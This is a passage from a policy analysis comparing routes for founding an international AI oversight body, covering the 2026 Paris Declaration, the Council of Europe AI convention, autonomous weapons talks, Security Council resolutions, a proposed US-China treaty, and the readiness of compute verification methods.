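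The incident channel most resembles the convention on early notification that followed Chernobyl. Both are easy to accept because they involve no inspections and each government writes its own reports. The channel may still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two countries that matter most, but it creates no organisation and gives neither side a way to check what the other leaves out.

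On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The countries were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

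The signatories promised three kinds of cooperation:

- a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and published results where these are not sensitive
- clearer responsibility for harm, with companies disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks
- early warning of serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers

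Some of the companies' promises go beyond earlier voluntary pledges about released products. The companies agreed to have ways to shut models down even during training and internal use, which covers the period before release, when a company might be using a new model to build the next one.

The promises on checking are weaker. Companies will support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and each country's own authorities remain responsible for oversight. The signatories set no deadline for any of this. On incident reporting, they committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

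The declaration therefore founds no organisation either. It relies partly on an existing network of government institutes that test AI, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This may turn out to be its most useful feature, because any inspectorate, whoever founded it, would also need the common tests and incident categories that the Paris signatories want. The Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring gave the test ban negotiators a similar head start.

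Companies rarely sign arms control agreements, but including them makes sense here because they own the models and employ most of the people who understand them. It also lets the declaration cover three leading American developers without their government taking part. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and several of the largest competitors have not made this promise.

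The UN Secretary-General has called for an international framework on AI within a year. Judging by the treaties described earlier, a year can be enough for a text that imposes light duties. The early notification convention was drafted in less than four weeks, though its drafters could rely on an existing agency and were responding to a recent disaster. None of the treaties described earlier that created a worldwide inspectorate went from first proposal to agreed text within a year. The IAEA's statute took almost three years and left most of the inspecting for later.

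### One AI treaty, and thirteen years of talks on weapons

The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its negotiating committee first met in April 2022, and its ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, just over two years later. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten signatories joined that day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union.

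Those two years are quick compared with the chemical weapons talks, and the convention's limited scope helps explain why. It requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The treaty would therefore mostly not cover an AI company while it trains a frontier model internally, which is the stage that worries forecasters most.

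Its members report to a conference of the parties, and each must have an independent domestic mechanism for overseeing compliance. There is no international inspectorate, so the arrangement is closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, where governments review one another's reports, than to the CWC.

The treaty needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it takes effect about three months after that. Even so, it was not in force a year after it opened for signature.

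The ratification model used earlier, with the same average of 5.5 years per government, suggests one reason. If all 57 states that took part in the negotiations had signed on the first day, the expected wait for any five ratifications would be

5.5 × (1/57 + 1/56 + 1/55 + 1/54 + 1/53) ≈ 0.5 years

With only the ten actual first-day signatories, it would be

5.5 × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 3.6 years

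Both figures are only illustrations, because they ignore later signatures and the rule about three Council of Europe members. But a low threshold saves little time if few governments sign at the start. The CWC needed thirteen times as many ratifications, but it also had thirteen times as many signatories within three days.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time, have moved more slowly. Members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in November 2013 to discuss them, held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2014, and handed the talks to a formal group of experts in 2017. The group works by consensus, like the Conference on Disarmament. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

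In 2023 Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Instead, on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules and extended the experts' work until 2028. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

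In Geneva, governments took thirteen years to move from agreeing to discuss autonomous weapons to agreeing to draft a text. The chemical weapons negotiators took about sixteen, from 1968 to 1984. Most governments would have moved faster on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three against, but the Geneva forum works by consensus, so an Assembly majority could not make it move faster.

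Autonomous weapons are in some ways harder to agree on than civilian AI, because armies already want them and an inspector could not easily tell from the outside how autonomous a drone is. Frontier AI has fewer makers and larger facilities. But the same governments would have to agree, and the two subjects overlap, since armed forces also use frontier models. If the experts finish on time in 2028 and the result is a treaty, states will only then begin to ratify it.

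## Which route could found an AI oversight body in time

The Security Council could found an AI inspectorate within weeks of the United States and China agreeing to one. Until they agree, it can't, because either can veto the resolution. A treaty between the two would probably take some months longer once they agreed, but would need the consent of fewer governments.

### Past durations and the planning windows

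The table shows how long each earlier body took to get from the start of serious talks, or from the event that prompted them, to its first inspection. The last column gives the shortest planning window, counted from December 2026, that the whole process would fit into.

| Precedent | Start to agreed text | Agreed text to first inspection | Total | Shortest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria mission | 37 days | 9 days | 46 days | One year |
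| UNSCOM | 34 days | 67 days | 101 days | One year |
| ABACC, from the joint declaration of 1990 | 8 months | 5 to 17 months | 13 to 25 months | Two years, or just over |
| INF Treaty, from the resumed talks of 1985 | 2.7 years | 206 days | 3.3 years | Five years |
| UNMOVIC | About a year | 1,076 days | About 4 years | Five years |
| IAEA | 2.9 years | 5 to 6 years | 8 to 9 years | Ten years |
| CWC, from the Soviet concession of 1987 | 5.1 years | 4.7 years | 9.8 years | Ten years |
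| CWC, from the working group of 1980 | 12.5 years | 4.7 years | 17.2 years | None |
| CTBT | 2.6 years | No inspection yet | Over 30 years | None |

Only the first three would fit into one or two years, and in each case the governments were ready to let inspectors in. Iraq had lost a war, Syria was facing air strikes, and Argentina and Brazil both wanted the inspections. Nobody can put the United States or China under the pressure that Iraq and Syria faced, so Argentina and Brazil are the better guide for an AI oversight body.

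A universal treaty with compulsory inspections fits only the ten-year window, and only if the count starts in 1987, when the Soviet Union had already accepted inspections on demand. Neither the United States nor China has accepted anything comparable for AI.

### A Council resolution after an AI incident

Suppose that an AI system causes serious harm in several countries next year and the Council meets the following day. Once its members had found a threat to the peace, a single resolution could order:

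- every government to report its largest data centres and the models that companies are training there
- the developer's home country to have the system shut down, preserve the records and admit investigators
- all governments to stop supplying AI chips to a named country or group
- the Secretary-General to propose an inspectorate by a fixed date

The Council has given broadly similar orders about terrorism, chemical weapons and Iraq. Investigators would take longer to arrive. The Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria, which had to find its own staff, took 98 days to become fully operational. AI has no counterpart to the OPCW that could send a team within a week.

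Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and both can veto a Security Council resolution founding an oversight body, as can Russia, Britain and France. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on binding measures under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto an order against an American company.

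Washington and Beijing could let the resolution pass by abstaining, as three permanent members did with UNMOVIC. But almost three years then went by before UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq, and an AI oversight body could wait longer if the reluctant permanent member were also the country to be inspected.

A serious AI incident might persuade governments to support an oversight body. After the attacks of September 2001 the Council acted in 17 days, but no permanent member was defending the attackers. An AI incident would quite possibly involve an American or Chinese product, and that country's government might protect the company, as Russia protected Syria by vetoing the renewal of the investigative mechanism. But a frightened government may want its rival's laboratories inspected badly enough to open its own. That would help a treaty as much as a resolution, and the Chernobyl accident did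 help treaty-making in 1986.

The Council route may also require new domestic legislation. A 1945 law lets an American president cut trade and communications with another country when the Council calls for it, but it does not cover sending foreign inspectors into an American company, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. Treaties can require legislation too. Congress passed the act that applied the CWC to American companies in 1998, the year after the United States ratified the treaty. A resolution therefore removes the need for ratification, but not for legislation. UNSCOM avoided this difficulty because Iraq's rulers could make law by decree.

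### A treaty between the United States and China

The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American group fears that humans would go extinct if companies used anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

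The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval. Governments would have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites open to inspectors.

The United States and China would be the first two members of an executive council, which could admit others. A technical body under the council would coordinate the inspections, and each country would also run its own checks. Inspectors from both would have to approve any training run above the lower limit in writing before it began, and be present for it.

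This means that only the United States and China would have to consent, but each would still have a veto. Either could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. Each country could therefore block an inspection of itself, a right that the Soviet Union gave up for chemical weapons in 1987. The draft relies on both countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers to make up for this.

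Governments would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to gather their chips and submit a register of them. But none of its fifteen articles covers entry into force or sets up a preparatory commission. For two countries, the missing clause could simply provide that the treaty enters into force once both have ratified it and that they apply it provisionally from signature.

If the treaty entered into force 176 days after signature, as the INF Treaty did, the chip registers would be due 296 days after signature. With provisional application, they would be due after 120 days. To have the registers by December 2027, the two governments would have to sign by about February 2027, or August 2027 with provisional application.

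Even 120 days may be optimistic, since most of the CWC's founding members missed its first deadline for declarations. Scher and colleagues mention a gentler timetable, in which governments would declare and centralise data centres with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The declarations, at least, would suit provisional application, because a government can list its largest data centres much more easily than it can let foreigners into them.

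#### Senate approval or an executive agreement

An American president can join an international agreement in three ways. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in both houses of Congress. A sole executive agreement needs no vote, but the president can promise only what existing presidential powers allow.

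Avoiding the Senate's treaty procedure does not necessarily save time. On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed one agreement limiting missile defences and another freezing the number of missile launchers on each side. President Nixon submitted the first as a treaty, and the Senate approved it on 3 August. He sent the second to both houses of Congress, which did not give final approval until late September. Both agreements took effect on 3 October.

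Sending an agreement to both houses lowers the majority it needs, so a determined minority cannot hold it up. The agreement would still fail if most senators opposed it. The nuclear test ban treaty did not win even a simple majority in the Senate in 1999, so it would have failed under either rule.

A sole executive agreement could take effect on the day of signature. It would suit a hotline, an exchange of lists or joint research, but it could not oblige a private company to admit Chinese inspectors. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States limits its armaments in a militarily significant way, and lawyers could dispute whether this covers frontier AI.

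The next president can also abandon such an agreement. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump has since withdrawn from it twice. Senate approval gives only limited protection against withdrawal, because Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously.

The fastest lawful route is probably to start exchanging information at once under an executive agreement while Congress works on a law to give inspectors access.

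#### What keeps the two governments apart

Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Just Security published their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), a day later. If Martin and Kelly are right, the two governments have misjudged their own interests, and persuasion might be enough to secure their cooperation.

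Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, emphasizes checking. She argues that restraint makes sense for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained, so she wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks the terms are the obstacle. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one.

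The timetable depends on which diagnosis is right. If the obstacle is a lack of confidence, engineers can bring an agreement closer by testing ways to verify it. If China objects to being second, better verification could make a bad deal less attractive by fixing China more firmly in that position. The Security Council can do little in either case.

Washington may be less committed to the talks than Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while the United States had issued no parallel statement. The dialogue has since produced an agreement between the two governments on a channel for AI incidents.

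### A universal treaty

An agreement between two countries leaves others free to keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

That gives the rest of the world about two years to join. A treaty that followed the CWC's timeline would miss the deadline even if governments had already agreed on the text.

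Slow negotiation would also make the limits themselves out of date. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued through five years of talks, the computing needed would fall by a factor of

3<sup>5</sup> = 243

A limit that was right at the start would then be 243 times too high. The recent acceleration in AI research would widen the gap.

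Drafters have known about this problem from the beginning. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a UN treaty to prohibit dangerous AI, with a limit of 10<sup>21</sup> operations and an international organisation to monitor it. Members would meet at least once a year to revise the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this treaty with later proposals, whose lowest thresholds for regulation go as high as 10<sup>25</sup>. People who all favour strict rules differ by a factor of 10,000, which suggests that governments could argue about the number for a long time. It is better to leave it to a technical body. Scher and colleagues propose one whose head could change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, and keeping it longer would require the executive council's agreement.

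Scholefield and colleagues also propose a treaty. Above a set amount of computing, companies would need audits of their models, security and management. A network of the government institutes that already test AI would oversee the audits and could halt development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Using existing institutes would save much of the time that the CWC's signatories spent building an agency, but it would not speed up ratification.

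Putting less into a universal treaty can also make it faster. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work the same review describes, recommend a framework convention, which states general duties first and adds the details later in separate protocols. They would list the protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them, and set up the verifying institution at the start.

Earlier framework treaties have mixed records. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two and a half years after its framework treaty, and it took effect about 15 months later. The UN climate convention took effect in under two years, but its Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. The difference is probably that companies could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals at a bearable cost, while coal and oil had no affordable replacement in the 1990s. Stopping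 frontier AI development looks more like the climate case.

### Doing without a treaty

Some researchers think any treaty would come too late. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, also cited in Scholefield and colleagues' review, point to great-power rivalry and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying a treaty. They would rather strengthen existing organisations and rely for now on non-binding declarations, which might lead to firmer commitments later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) accepts that new institutions may take years or decades but argues that the first steps have already happened. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends that the two countries pursue "AI safety in parallel", an approach he calls modest and pragmatic.

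In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious body, an International AI Organisation that would set standards and certify the countries that enforce them. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The founders could make it a non-governmental body, like the one that sets international industrial standards, so founding it would not require ratification. But the trade restrictions would give countries their reason to seek certification, and many governments would need legislation to impose them.

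Critics of the voluntary approach say it lacks oversight. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that company leaders' own warnings require urgent international legal efforts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that developers' own reports do not replace external checks. Recent events support the critics. The declarations and channels of the past three years were agreed quickly, but none gives an outsider the right to inspect anything. They are still useful preparation, because an inspectorate will need the common tests and definitions they produce.

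### Does shortage of time favour the Council?

A simple argument for using a Security Council resolution is that it is faster than a treaty and AI leaves little time.

The Security Council is faster once its members agree. UNSCOM went from agreed text to first inspection 139 days faster than the INF Treaty, the closest model for an agreement between two great powers, and about four and a half years faster than the CWC. The Council has no such advantage in reaching agreement, as the long arguments over UNMOVIC and Resolution 1540 showed.

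The shortage of time is also likely, though less certain, and governments can do something about it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to control AI lack time most of all, and that the United States and China could help create more of it. Both governments would have to consent.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out the time needed to get that consent. A rough model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the United States and China are equally likely to agree in any month until they do, and that the average wait is five years. This number is invented. If the window is *w* years long and the route needs *p* years after agreement, the chance of a first inspection within the window is

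1 − e<sup>−(*w* − *p*)/*m*</sup>

where *m* is the average wait for agreement. The table uses UNSCOM's 67 days for the Council and the INF Treaty's 206 days for a treaty.

| Window | Council, 5-year average wait | Treaty, 5-year average wait | Treaty, 2.5-year average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 15% | 8% | 16% |
| Two years | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| Five years | 62% | 59% | 83% |

With a one-year window, using a Security Council resolution instead of a treaty nearly doubles the chance of success, which helps about as much as halving the time the two governments take to agree. With a two-year window, using the Council adds five percentage points, while halving the time to agreement adds nineteen. With a five-year window, the choice of route hardly matters.

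The model is biased toward the Council route in two ways. It leaves out the other three vetoes, and it assumes that the treaty waits for ratification, when provisional application or an executive agreement would remove most of that delay. On the other hand, a Senate fight like the one over the CWC would add years to a treaty, a risk the Council route avoids.

### What governments could prepare now

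Preparation shortens the time after agreement, which is the part governments can control. If Wagman is right about confidence, preparation could also bring agreement closer.

The existing draft texts come from researchers, and the one by Scher and colleagues leaves many technical definitions to annexes that nobody has written. Officials could start writing those annexes without deciding whether they want a treaty. They could also agree early on an entry-into-force clause, which the test ban's negotiators failed to do.

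Inspectors are harder to find, but AI has a pool of people who test models, similar to the experts from the Geneva talks that UNSCOM had. By early 2025 Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States had government institutes that did this testing, and researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. The British and American institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research employ more testers.

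Far fewer people have experience of the other half of the job, which is finding the chips and checking how they are being used. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. These people best understand frontier training runs, but they work for the companies that would be inspected. UNSCOM did not have to recruit its experts from the Iraqi factories it inspected. Governments could set up a standing roster of inspectors that includes people on leave from AI companies, who would be barred from inspecting their own employer. The roster would take time to assemble, but governments could start before they agree on a treaty.

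The methods are at different stages.

| Task | How ready it is, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Finding data centres with the power of 100,000 H100s | Easy, because such sites are hard to hide |
| Finding those with 10,000 | Probably possible for intelligence services |
| Finding those with 1,000 | Unclear |
| Finding those with under 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| Checking use through inspectors on site | Possible now, with continuing physical access |
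| Checking use through secure devices on the chips | Two to five years for the best versions, months for weaker ones |

Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would first need major investment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, describes three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

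The companies seem to want that work done. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

American and Chinese officials could also rehearse inspections, as the chemical weapons negotiators did. They could start with one ordinary data centre in each country, volunteered by its owner, where they would count the chips and try to establish what those chips were running. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing group where officials could arrange these rehearsals. The group would be modelled on a channel between the two countries' armed forces, with technical officials and company representatives in its subgroups.

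A rehearsal would reveal some security information, which would worry both governments. But that is a much smaller risk than discovering during a crisis that the inspectors cannot tell permitted from forbidden computing.

### The case against haste

A body founded in a hurry may have design flaws, as UNSCOM did in its funding. For AI, confidentiality is a bigger worry than funding. The CWC's negotiators spent years on rules to protect chemical companies' secrets. An AI inspector could come close to some of the world's most valuable software, and a leak could give a dangerous model to anyone who wanted one.

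The tests might also give false assurance. In 2024 Britain's AI institute said that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues call evaluation an immature science. Governments that had just created an inspectorate would be under pressure to treat a passed test as permission to continue. An early inspectorate would do better to check facts it can establish, such as how many chips a site holds, and wait to judge safety until the methods improve.

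Support prompted by a shock can fade with it, as Russia's support for the Joint Investigative Mechanism did. Some of the powers in these AI drafts could also be abused. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, though they think an unregulated race is worse.

These are good reasons to keep a quickly founded body small, but weaker reasons to wait, because most of the delay in past negotiations was not spent improving the design. The governments that asked for the test ban's worst clause fully understood what it would do.

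#### Interim bodies

The usual answer to the case against haste is to found a temporary arrangement and replace it later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes a version in which China and the NATO countries agree to cap computing for a fixed period. A new organisation, founded at the start, would use that time to decide under what conditions governments could safely raise the cap. The signatories would not have to settle that question, the hardest one, before they began.

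Finke admits that with a fixed end date, companies could spend the period preparing to expand as soon as it ended, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby. He also recommends that members be able to leave at four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about that long to build and members would not want to fall behind an outsider. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Four months may persuade more governments to join, but it is much shorter than the 506 days that UNSCOM would have needed to set up monitoring even with Iraq's cooperation, so a member could leave before the system to monitor it was finished.

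Temporary bodies tend to last too long or end too soon. Some, like the GATT and the test ban's preparatory commission, last for decades, while a single veto can block the renewal of a Security Council body that has an expiry date. The founders of an interim AI body could have it close when the treaty meant to replace it enters into force, rather than on a fixed date. It might then last too long, but that seems a lesser risk than letting oversight lapse while companies are automating their own research. Anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will disagree.

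#### Using the routes in sequence

Governments can combine the two routes. For Syria's chemical weapons, Russia and the United States first agreed the terms, and the Security Council then made them binding. The same order would suit AI. The United States and China could begin with an executive agreement to exchange lists of large data centres, then sign a treaty on inspections and provisionally apply as much of it as they could. The Council could extend some of the duties to every other country without waiting for ratification, which would fill part of the two-year gap that a universal treaty would miss.

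Scher and colleagues sketch a similar progression as one possible path, without dates. It starts with joint declarations, then moves through confidential disclosures and tested verification to a full agreement. Their draft gives the Security Council a smaller role. Countries would normally appeal to it, or try sanctions, before using force against a state building superintelligence.

The Council step would be the most contested. An AI resolution that applied to every country might, like Resolutions 1373 and 1540, lead only to reports, perhaps with controls on chip sales. The old objection to fifteen states making law for everyone else would be stronger if two states had written the rules for an industry they dominate, particularly if those rules stopped other countries from catching up. A resolution that promised those countries a share in the benefits of AI, and set a date for negotiating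 the universal treaty, would be easier to defend but would probably take longer to agree.
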